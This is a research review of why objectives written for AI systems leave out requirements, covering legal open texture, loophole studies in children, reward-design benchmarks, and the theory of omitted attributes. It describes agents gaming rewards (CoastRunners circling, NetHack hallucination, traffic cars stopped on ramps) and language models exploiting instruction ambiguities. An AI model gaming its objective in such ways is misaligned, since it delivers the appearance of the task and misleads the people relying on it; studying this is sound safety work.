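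Hart called this feature of rules their "open texture". He argued that it arises because the people who make rules can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully settled their aims. A council that wanted a quiet park may never have considered how much quiet it would give up to let children enjoy toy cars, so it has to decide when a toy car turns up. The foresight and communication accounts both assume that the specifier's wishes already settle the matter, but on Hart's view they sometimes don't. Unsettled aims don't explain the case of the molecular smiling faces, which nearly everyone would reject at once, but they do mean that some gaps in an objective are also gaps in V.

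The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart in 1958 with the example of a working military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, yet it isn't obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that even cases that seem easy depend on what a rule is for. This supports Ullman and Bridgers, since it suggests that people work out a rule's purpose even when they think they are only reading its words.

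Courts sometimes respond differently to unforeseen cases. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had poisoned his grandfather to secure an inheritance, and New York's law on wills, read literally, gave it to him. The state's highest court refused to let him inherit, reasoning that the legislators would have excluded murderers if they had thought of the case. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court held that a law against moving stolen motor vehicles between states didn't cover an aeroplane. It declined to guess what Congress would have written if it had thought of aircraft, partly because people should have fair warning of what is a crime. So even trained interpreters sometimes have good reasons not to act on what a rule-maker would probably have wanted.

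### Do people know when others have understood them?

If people read their own meaning into their words, they should overestimate how well others understand them. Keysar and Henly tested this in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002) by asking people to say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning. Schonwlad describes the procedure in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. In each of 40 pairs, a speaker read a listener 12 sentences with ambiguous grammar, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and four with an ambiguous word, such as "letter". The speaker then judged whether the listener had understood.

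Listeners misunderstood 39% of the time. Speakers thought they had succeeded in 46% of those failures, but thought they had failed in only 12% of their successes. (Schonwlad describes the 46% as the share of *apparent successes* that were failures, which is impossible given the other two figures.) Together, these figures imply that speakers expected listeners to understand about 72% of the sentences, when listeners actually understood 61%, a real but not huge bias.

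The speakers made this mistake even though the researchers had told them the sentences were ambiguous. They seem to have trusted their intonation to make the meaning clear, since they overestimated less with ambiguous words, which intonation can't clarify. In a second experiment, people who knew the intended meaning listened to recordings of the pairs, and they did not systematically overestimate how much the listeners had understood. So knowing what someone means isn't enough to produce the illusion. Keysar thinks the effort of speaking makes it harder to see that one's words are unclear.

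The experiment is limited evidence about objectives for machines, for two reasons. The speakers knew both meanings of each sentence, so the experiment can't show whether they would have spotted the second meaning themselves, which is what Ullman and Bridgers's account is about. Also, Fay, Page and Serfaty (2010), in *Listeners influence speakers’ perceived communication effectiveness*, found that speakers overestimated their success only when a listener was present. An engineer who writes a reward function alone has no listener, so the bias may be weaker.

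Listeners can be overconfident too. In Schonwlad's account, they were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) reports that Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of Northern Jiangsu Chinese, while Mandarin speakers did the reverse. Both groups were more confident about the language closer to their own, and this confidence helped to explain the overestimation. Familiar names for the terms in a reward function may similarly reassure an engineer, but this is a guess.

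### People who look for unintended readings

When it suits them, people often search for readings that the speaker didn't intend, although the Arbital explanations suggest that they find this hard. In 1917, Russian officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march by several thousand mill-workers. *Loopholes*, a paper on deliberate misunderstandings, recounts that the Cossacks lined up their horses as ordered, then sat still while the marchers ducked underneath.

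Children also use loopholes at home. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) reports a survey of 260 parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. After reading a definition with examples, 93% of the parents correctly identified a loophole in a short story. The parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past. One child, told to do some reading, read one sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to a different couch. The habit typically began at age five or six, peaked at seven or eight and faded at nine or ten.

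Bridgers and colleagues then gave 55 adults stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused, or found a loophole. The adults thought that a child who found a loophole would get into less trouble than one who refused, by about 0.65 points on a four-point scale, and that the parent would find the loophole funnier. This helps explain why people use loopholes. The advantage may shrink in serious cases, since Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) report in *Skirting the Sacred* that moral violations make intentional misunderstandings worse. In the later studies in *Loopholes*, people expected others to use loopholes mostly when the two sides' goals conflicted and refusing would have bad consequences.

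*Learning Loopholes*, which reports four studies with 733 participants, also found that children got better at inventing loopholes between the ages of five and ten, a harder task than spotting one in a story. So people can search for unintended readings, and a strong version of the Arbital explanations, in which such readings just don't come to mind, is wrong.

The loophole studies fit a weaker version of the foresight explanation rather well. A child who is told to leave nothing on the floor puts all the toys on the bed to keep playing with them. The child is looking for a reading they would like, as Arbital's filter predicts. The parent has no such motive and evidently keeps giving instructions that contain loopholes, although parents may not think it worth the effort to close them. Someone specifying an objective is in the parent's position. The loopholes in these studies are also very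 ordinary, involving beds, couches and single sentences, so someone who can find them may still be unable to think of molecular smiling faces.

### Where the two accounts predict different things

The foresight and communication explanations often fit the same event, such as an engineer's surprise at a flipped Lego block. They lead to different predictions when someone changes the instruction or the listener.

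| Change | If the problem is foresight | If the problem is communication |
|---|---|---|
| The specifier adds caveats | Each one removes an outcome the specifier has now thought of | They don't stop a listener who is determined to misunderstand |
| The specifier appeals to common ground | It adds no information about consequences | It helps if the listener can work out what the specifier means |
| The executor infers the intention | Outcomes that neither side foresaw still occur | Most failures disappear, if the executor also wants to help |

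Ullman and Bridgers imagine someone who asks a genie to "make me rich" and then hurriedly rules out murdered parents, stolen money and turning things into gold. They argue that each caveat gives the genie another chance to misunderstand. That is plausible for a genie, a lawyer or a cunning child, but an optimiser isn't trying to misunderstand anything. If the Lego reward had also specified which way up the red block should be, flipping it over would no longer have worked. So for machines that optimise a fixed formula, the foresight account better predicts the effect of a single caveat, though this leaves open what happens when people keep adding them.

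An appeal to common ground can rule out unwanted readings without listing them. A parent who asks "can you do your homework?" can add "you know what I mean" to block the answer "yes, I can". Ullman and Bridgers accept that this wouldn't work on a machine that only optimises a loss function. John and colleagues agree that people should emphasise common ground where it exists, but point out that it often doesn't. They also mention an experiment, raised in another commentary, in which participants gamed their instructions because the instructions seemed arbitrary, and stopped when the instructions were clear and procedurally fair. Since both clarity and fairness changed, the result doesn't show whether the participants had misunderstood the instructions or had been unwilling to follow them.

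The best test of the two accounts would be an agent that infers intentions. A rat-catcher in Hanoi could understand exactly what the officials want, share their goal, and still lay poison that gets into the wells. Communicating the goal better wouldn't have prevented this. The foresight account predicts that such failures will continue however well machines understand people, while the communication account predicts that they will be a small share of all failures.

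The prediction also depends on the executor wanting what the specifier wants, and the Hanoi breeders didn't. Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes Ullman as saying that AI models can't yet infer the spirit of a rule. But *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) found that some models given a conflicting goal noticed an ambiguity in their instructions and exploited it.

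## What do people leave out when they write objectives?

Several groups of researchers have studied objectives that people wrote, or watched people check objectives written by someone else. Different objectives left out different things: the scope of a rule, the steps of a task, how to do the task, what harm to avoid along the way, or how much weight to give a rare disaster.

### The scope of a rule

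In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) tested whether a speed limit, which a car is either above or not, is a complete instruction. They asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of one. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks to write a program that compared the recorded speeds of a commuter's Toyota Prius with the limits along its route and issued mock tickets.

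The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs all processed the same drive, but issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. The law doesn't define a single offence when a computer is measuring speed continuously. Suppose the car records its speed once a second, and the driver spends a minute at 3 mph over the limit. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 60 tickets. A program that groups consecutive readings into one offence issues one ticket, and a program that applies the 5 to 10 mph tolerance police officers usually allow issues none.

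Legislators never had to choose between these programs because an officer with a speed gun can't take thousands of readings. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that laws assume leniency and discretion without saying so, whereas a programmer has to settle every question of context in advance. The speed limit was specific enough for police officers but became under-specified when a computer took over, much as "move the boxes" is specific enough for a worker but not for a robot.

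After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and that she would agree if she could add a secret exemption for herself. The programmers may have recognised a gap between what they had written and what they thought was right, but some had been told to implement the letter of the law, so the gap wasn't necessarily their mistake. Many drivers would also dislike perfect enforcement of even a well-written limit.

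### Steps that a listener can fill in

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured what people leave implicit when they describe physical tasks. They showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks, such as sorting objects into bins, and collected 750 instructions by asking them to write what they would tell another person to do. They then split each task into steps, each with an action, an object and a destination, and checked how much of this information each instruction included.

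| | Tasks with one step | Tasks with three or more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Actions, objects and destinations mentioned in some form | 95% | 74% |
| Actions, objects and destinations stated outright | 89% | 27% |
| Separately stated steps per step required | 1.00 | 0.21 |

As tasks got longer, people spelled out less of what the tasks involved. They wrote things like "put all the yellow objects in the left bin", which leaves the listener to find the yellow objects and work out that each needs its own trip. People condensed their instructions most when a simple rule covered the whole task, and they listed steps individually when there was no such rule. These omissions don't look like oversights, because this is a sensible way to talk to another person.

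These omissions made robots fail more often, though. Xu and Wu tested three AI systems that control robot arms from written instructions, using 120 simulated tasks and systematically varying the instructions. The best system succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. Its success rate fell by 4.5 percentage points when the instruction described the desired result instead of the action, and by 15.2 when it stated only an intention, such as wanting the table clear. The rate fell by 11.1 points when the instruction left out what an object or destination was, but by only 2.8 when it described the object or destination in a way that the robot had to resolve by looking.

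These robots failed because they couldn't work out or carry out the task, not because they found an alternative that scored well. The experiment therefore shows what people omit, but not that the omissions lead to specification gaming. The scoring also covers only actions, objects and destinations, so an instruction could still get full marks without including "and don't chip the mug".

People write more when they expect a literal-minded reader. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals who were early adopters of AI to specify a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI. The AI versions were much more exhaustive. One participant's AI version included everything in the colleague's version and added rules about daily updates, tone, when to ask for help and never making assumptions. People may be less thorough in everyday use,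 as the vague prompts given to coding agents suggest. The study also can't show whether the extra detail covered what would have gone wrong, because nobody ran the specifications.

### How to do the task

Some of the clearest evidence about manner comes from BIRD, a benchmark introduced in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026). Iterative reward design means proposing a reward, training a policy on it, looking at the resulting behaviour and revising the reward. Engineers have long done this by hand, but BIRD compares methods in which a language model does it.

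In the main comparison, the model Claude Opus 5 received a description of a simulated robot task and information about the simulator's code. It did not see the *reference reward*, the reward function supplied with the simulator. For most methods, it wrote eight reward functions in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 policies. Some methods then chose the best candidate by its score on the benchmark or the reference reward, while others had the model judge frames from a video. The researchers write the aim as

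R* ∈ argmax E[F(A(R))]

where R is a reward function that the model proposes, A(R) is the policy that results from training on it, and F is the score that the benchmark gives that policy. So R is only a means of raising F. But F is also a specification, and if it leaves out something that matters, a better search for R won't put it back.

Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips covering 22 tasks to find out whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged *completion* (whether the robot did the task) and, for most clips, *naturalness* (whether it did the task in the way they expected). They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip.

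The clearest failures were in two tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. The reference reward for walking combines an upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second and low effort. Each is a reasonable aim, but a robot can meet all three without walking as a person does. Raters saw 67 learned policies on the two tasks. Nine of these earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the robots flailed their limbs wildly, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

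Training sometimes produces odd movements even with a good reward, so the researchers also scripted two robots by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, yet both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. The reference reward itself therefore allows these behaviours. It came with the benchmark, so the language model did not cause that omission.

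The ratings came from only two people, both authors of the paper, which is a very small sample. This matters less for the humanoid tasks, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident in every one. It matters more elsewhere. On clips that both people rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion (24 clips) but only 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips). They were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings for a set of robot-arm tasks, and in 47% for robots that help people with personal care.

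The two ratings were also hard to separate, because completion and naturalness had a correlation of 0.83. On the humanoid tasks, the average completion rating was just 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average benchmark score was 0.33. The raters apparently thought that most of these robots had hardly walked or crawled. If so, the reward left out part of what makes a movement count as walking, rather than a finishing touch such as grace. Such cases weren't typical of the whole sample, however. The raters gave 75 clips a high completion score, and only 11 of those (15%) got a very low score for naturalness.

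The disagreement over naturalness suggests that adding "do it naturally" to the objective would not be enough. When two colleagues watch the same arm pick up the same object and disagree about whether it moved as expected, part of the problem may be that they haven't settled what they want. The same was true of Hart's council and the toy car, but not of backwards hopping.

### Harm along the way

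One of BIRD's robots learned to scratch an itch on a person's arm. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but it evidently lacks a firm limit on that force. When a reward adds up points over a long attempt, many good moments can make up for one terrible one. BIRD's own measure for this group of tasks has the same weakness. It is the fraction of 1,000 time steps in which the tool is on target with an acceptable force, so a single crushing step lowers the score by at most a thousandth. The simulator's makers had also supplied a separate reward meant to reflect human preferences, and the scratching robot did badly on it. So they had thought about the patient's experience, but the reference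 reward didn't capture it well enough.

Watching the robot might not have revealed the problem, because force is hard to see on video. The raters' completion scores correlated with the benchmark's at only 0.36 on the personal-care tasks, compared with 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks. The raters also tended to be too generous, since the robot often seemed to be touching the person when it wasn't. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, describes a similar case. People watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. Nay points out that experienced researchers hadn't prevented the problem even in a tightly controlled setting, though the remedy seems obvious afterwards.

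### Rare disasters

Someone writing an objective can account for a possible disaster and still give it far too little weight. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) found this when they reviewed reward functions from published research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They developed eight simple checks, such as whether a reward function leaves out something that matters, whether it has loopholes and whether it ranks outcomes as people would. Nearly every reward function they could check had flaws.

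One check compares a car that completes its journey, a car that never moves and a car that crashes. Most people would rank them in that order, but some of the published rewards gave a higher total to the crash than to staying still. Another check works out how much risk a reward tolerates. Write G for the total reward from each outcome. Driving scores better than staying parked as long as the chance of a crash is below

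p* = (G(journey) − G(parked)) / (G(journey) − G(crash))

In an invented example, a completed journey earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 100. Driving and staying parked score equally on average when the chance of a crash, p*, is 100/200. So although one crash cancels out a whole successful journey, a car that crashes on 49% of its trips still scores better than one that stays parked. To bring p* down to one in a million, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 100 million points.

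Knox and colleagues compared the crash risk allowed under the published rewards with an estimated crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Every reward they could test this way would have favoured driving over staying parked, even for a car that crashed much more often than those teenagers. The designers seem to have chosen a penalty for crashes without working out how much risk it would allow.

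Nay imagines a client who tells an AI adviser to maximise expected wealth at retirement. The adviser picks an extremely risky strategy because it has the highest average return. But the client wanted a comfortable retirement, which a high average return doesn't guarantee.

Some of the missing requirements identified in the driving review could be deliberate simplifications. The review covered research papers, most of which were trying to show that a learning method worked, and the researchers might have chosen a different reward for a car on a public road.

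### Rewards that look right one moment at a time

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% thought the results were less than optimal.

The researchers then watched experts design a reward for a very simple simulated world. Food and water are in different places, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its task is to spend as little time hungry as possible. The experts chose how many points the agent would get for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They typically assigned points according to how good they thought each combination was.

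This sounds reasonable, but a learning algorithm maximises the total over time. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for each moment when it is fed and not thirsty, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 whenever it is thirsty. Now compare two policies, again with invented numbers:

| Policy | Fed, not thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Thirsty | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel between food and water | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |
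| Stay beside the water | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.45 |

The points rank the combinations of hunger and thirst sensibly, but the agent scores highest by never eating. Both are in the reward, so no requirement is missing in the ordinary sense. The designer compared individual moments instead of whole policies, which is the comparison the task needed. Booth and colleagues found that this moment-by-moment approach led experts to write rewards that failed to express the task.

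Testing a reward by training an agent on it doesn't reliably reveal the mistake. Booth and colleagues also found evidence that experts fitted their rewards to the particular learning algorithm they were using, so that a reward which seemed to work might fail with another algorithm. (A technique called inverse reward design takes this sort of problem for granted, treating a written reward as mere evidence of what its author wants.)

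BIRD has a related result for language models. It measured the distance between each round's best reward and a reference reward, for four methods on ten robot-arm tasks over five rounds. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. The distance fell significantly in only 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. The rewards were getting better at producing high-scoring policies without becoming more like the reference. The reference reward has its own gaps, so distance from it doesn't measure distance from what people want. Still, the result is a reason not to treat better test results as a sign that a reward now captures what its author meant.

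### Does expertise help?

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent omissions, since Booth and colleagues' participants were experts and the driving rewards came from papers in leading venues. It's harder to say whether expertise reduces them, because neither study compared experts with beginners.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) did make such a comparison, using specifications that someone else had written. Siu, Leahy and Mann recruited 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to state and prove what a system will do. The participants read sets of rules for a player in a simple game of capture the flag and had to decide whether a player that followed them would always stay safe and complete its task. This is close to asking whether the rules allow behaviour that the specifier would reject.

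Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve whatever rules they saw, so they did better on valid specifications than on faulty ones, where they overlooked ways of following the rules and still losing. People with training in formal methods did only slightly better than the others, and were more overconfident. The rules appeared as formulas, in ordinary English or as a decision tree, and no format solved the problem. The possibilities people missed were ordinary moves in a small game, so strangeness can't explain why they missed them.

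In the speed-limit study, one group of programmers received a detailed written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed. Their programs still differed from one another, but less than the other groups' did. The lawyer's knowledge may have helped, or the programs may have been more alike simply because more decisions had been made in advance. Agreement between programs also doesn't prove that they issued the right tickets. Specialist knowledge doesn't guarantee a shared reading either. *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, by Escher et al., describes a preliminary experiment in which experts in both law and computer science built tools that apply a statute. The experts differed considerably in how they understood the law and turned it into code.

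The type of expertise probably matters. A lawyer may notice that a rule doesn't define an offence, and a nurse may notice that a scratching robot needs a limit on force. Knowing how to write a reward function or read a logical formula doesn't teach someone about law or nursing. But none of these studies tested whether specialists in the task find more gaps than specialists in specifications.

### Why was the requirement missing?

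These studies are much better evidence that people leave things out than of why they do. The backwards-hopping robot has several possible explanations. The people who wrote the walking reward may never have imagined it, as Arbital would predict. They may have read "upright, moving forward, low effort" as "walk", which would fit Ullman and Bridgers's account. Or they may have known that the reward allowed strange gaits and used it anyway because a human gait is hard to put into a formula.

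The last explanation is common enough to be a serious problem for the other two. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off facing every reward designer. A reward given only for success may match the goal well, but an agent that almost never succeeds will learn little from it. Designers therefore also reward partial progress, which speeds up learning but can make the objective less accurate. A designer who does this may have foreseen the inaccuracy and accepted it.

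Xu and Wu's participants most likely left things out because they were writing for another person, who would know what to do. Their instructions therefore can't show what they would have told a robot. In the speed-limit study, the programmers had to choose what counted as an offence, so at least some of them must have noticed the gap in the law, but the programs don't show whether the others did. Siu and colleagues' participants come closest to showing a failure of foresight, because they were looking for flaws and missed them. But they may have misunderstood the rules or lost track of the steps, rather than failed to imagine what a player could do.

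None of these studies has a record of which alternatives people had considered before they saw the result. A designer who watches a robot hop backwards may sincerely say "I never thought of that", or may now find it so obvious that they believe they knew all along. Asking designers beforehand to list every odd behaviour they can think of that would score well would help to separate those who hadn't thought of hopping from those who had accepted the risk. But the request might also prompt them to think of hopping, which would change what the experiment was meant to measure.

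## Why does optimisation find what people missed, and can a longer specification stop it?

A missing requirement does no harm if whoever pursues the goal meets that requirement anyway, as a worker does by walking around a vase. But an optimiser compares options only by their score on U, so if giving up something U leaves out raises the score even slightly, the option that gives it up ranks higher.

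### Why the highest score tends to lie at an extreme

Take a robot that scratches an itch. Suppose it has 100 units of effort to divide between scratching strokes, s, and the patient's comfort, c, so that s + c = 100. The patient values both, with diminishing returns, but the designer's objective counts only the strokes:

V = √s + √c

U = √s

| Strokes (s) | Comfort (c) | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
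| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

As the robot goes from 20 strokes to 50, U and V rise together, so a designer watching it could reasonably conclude that U is a good objective. Beyond 50, U keeps rising while V falls. At 80 the patient is no better off than at the start, and at 100, where U is highest, the patient has no comfort left.

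The best score must be at c = 0, because comfort uses up effort and adds nothing to U. A robot that spends any effort on comfort could score higher by spending it on strokes instead. Arbital calls this *edge instantiation*, where the options that score highest on an objective other than V tend to be "strange, weird, and extreme" when judged by V. People are also least likely to think of those options.

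The harm at the extreme depends on V. With square roots, the patient still gets 10 from the strokes alone. If V = ln s + ln c instead, V is 7.8 at 50 strokes, 4.6 with one unit of effort on comfort, and about 0 with a hundredth of a unit. Cutting effort on comfort from one unit to a hundredth raises U by only 0.05. Further cuts would add even less to U, while V would fall without limit.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

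Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and the value to that person, V, rises with each of them. The objective U includes only J of these attributes, where J < L. A constraint limits how much of all the attributes the world can contain at once, and increasing any attribute uses up some of that limit.

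Their first result is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from U is at its minimum. The reason is the same as for the scratching robot. This might be tolerable if the minimum isn't very low, so their second result gives the conditions under which it is disastrous.

Suppose that, for every number v, the set of possible states with V of at least v is compact (closed and bounded). Then optimising any continuous U that rises with each attribute it mentions but omits at least one will eventually push V down to v or lower, however low v is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some v, there is an incomplete U that an optimiser can push as high as possible while V keeps returning to at least v.

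Compactness here means roughly that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad overall. The logarithmic version of the scratching example meets this condition if we measure strokes and comfort on a logarithmic scale.

| Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| U always rewards more of what it mentions | A walking reward with a target speed |
| All the attributes draw on a shared limit | Skill that improves everything at once |
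| Going far in any direction is impossible or bad overall | V = s + c, where extra strokes fully make up for lost comfort |
| An omitted attribute can fall very low | A physical stop that keeps the tool's force within a safe range |
| U never changes | A designer who revises U while the robot works |

The result depends mainly on the shared limit and the compactness condition. Together they mean that an optimiser can't keep increasing the attributes in U without reducing something else, and that the loss eventually outweighs the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this where further increases in an attribute add less value or take more resources, which is common.

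They illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. In the simulation, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

The theorem covers what happens eventually, but it doesn't establish how much optimisation it takes before V starts to fall. A real system might stop training at the equivalent of 50 strokes, so we need experiments to find out whether stronger optimisers do more harm in practice.

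### Does stronger search find more loopholes?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that if a reward is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate way to exploit it, whereas a weaker algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer intended.

The best-known loophole comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also get points for hitting targets along the course. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, mostly from the researchers involved, includes OpenAI's description of the case. OpenAI's researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong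 way, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

The researchers expected the agent to finish the race and didn't foresee that circling the lagoon would earn the most reward. Dharna and colleagues point out that with no lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle forever. So the researchers couldn't have found the fault by reading the reward alone.

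In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to measure whether stronger agents find more loopholes. One agent exploiting a loophole can't show this, so they compared agents of different strengths. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game, and paired each with a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, mainly varying the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

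The true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic a little, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Most cars were already on the highway, so this raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped cars were stuck. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would not have seen this problem.

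In the COVID task, the reward covered public health and the economy but left out political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before clear signs of infection. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but governments may find it hard to impose restrictions when the public can't see a reason for them.

Checking whether the flawed reward correlates with the true one would have caught some of these problems but not all. The two rewards were negatively correlated in the merging task, but they were positively correlated in the other environments, where some agents still did worse on the true reward.

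Stronger agents did not always do worse on the true reward. One Atari reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and scored more points. The theorem's shared limit doesn't apply here, since skill improved both. But longer training on another Atari reward, which Pan and colleagues counted as harmless, lowered the true reward.

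The type of flaw may matter too. Four of the nine rewards included the right requirements but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm. The other five measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered too few places, and four of them did harm. The sample is very small, but it fits the idea that omissions are worse than wrong weights.

A case from the dungeon game NetHack shows how a better search method can expose a loophole that earlier methods had missed. The agent had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It recorded an unprecedented 40% success rate, so the researchers looked at what it was doing. It stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate and see monsters as random characters. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. The researchers suspected that their method had found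 this because it explored more of the game, but they didn't test that explanation.

Stronger search can also lead an agent away from a loophole, because it finds higher scores, and those sometimes come from doing the task properly. In Minecraft, an easily found glitch let agents earn the reward for an item without really making it, but they couldn't use the item afterwards. One agent kept exploiting the glitch and never learned to make a pickaxe. Another, which had started with more training on the basics, made real tools, and these led to larger rewards later.

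We can't infer from these cases how often optimisers find loopholes. Dharna and colleagues chose theirs because they were surprising, and there is no count of the projects in which nothing surprising happened. Pan and colleagues' five out of nine isn't a general rate either, because they wrote flawed rewards on purpose.

### Does it help to add requirements?

Adding a rule to close a loophole is the obvious fix, and it sometimes works. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played Pokémon Red and got a reward for each new screen it saw. It stayed in the first town, where the moving water and flowers kept producing slightly different screens. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began exploring the rest of the map.

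The argument against relying on such patches is called *nearest unblocked strategy*. According to Arbital, if a penalty rules out a bad option, the next-highest-scoring option will often be similar and still bad. Suppose programmers want an AI to make people happy and find that it plans to give them heroin. If they forbid heroin, cocaine may now score highest. If they forbid every known drug, the AI may invent a new one. If they forbid it to give people drugs at all, it may pay someone else to do so. Each rule removes the options it covers, but drugs still score well for the same reason as before.

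The argument applies only when there are too many options to check. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre works because there are only nine squares and no other square is nearly equivalent to the centre. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to make people happy. One could also take the argument as a reason never to build a machine that maximises happiness with a list of exceptions, in which case the patches wouldn't matter.

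A simulated game of hide-and-seek supports a looser version of the argument, that closing one loophole can leave quite different ones open. At first the playing area had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving. The agents then learned many of the strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways and climbing over walls with ramps. But the hiders also learned to push ramps out through the boundary at its corners, and the seekers learned to "surf" across the area on top of boxes. These tricks had little in common with running away, so they weren't the *nearest* unblocked strategy.

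A patch can help without solving the problem, as the scratching robot shows. Suppose the patient also values dignity, d, with s + c + d = 100 and V = √s + √c + √d. The robot starts with 20 units on strokes and 40 each on c and d.

| Rule | s | c | d | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, before optimisation | 20 | 40 | 40 | 17.1 |
| Maximise strokes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Maximise strokes, with comfort at least 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 13.8 |
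| Maximise strokes, with comfort and dignity both at least 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 17.3 |

The first patch recovers over half of the loss. Comfort ends up at 30, the minimum the rule allows, and dignity falls to zero because no rule protects it. The patient is better off than at the start only once the list covers everything and the minimum levels are sensible. Likewise, one omitted attribute is enough for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem to hold.

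A longer objective can also be worse than a shorter one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple world in which an agent can reach a final goal with a large reward, M. An intermediate goal helps it get there, but the agent loses 1 point for each step it stays there. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate goal a reward of M/20. Reaching the final goal commits the agent to a long period without reward, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate goal forever. Under the true reward, it then loses a point at every step. Similarly, the targets in the boat race rewarded something that normally happens on the way to the finish, so the agent did not need to finish.

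### How close to complete does an objective have to be?

Some incomplete objectives are harmless, so it would be useful to know which. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call U and V *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

U(π) < U(π′) but V(π) > V(π′)

If there is no such pair, then a change of policy that raises U can never lower V, and the two are *unhackable*.

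Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward that counts no rooms is unhackable but useless. Adding the attic makes it hackable, because the reward then ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Adding the bedroom as well makes it unhackable again, although it still leaves out the kitchen.

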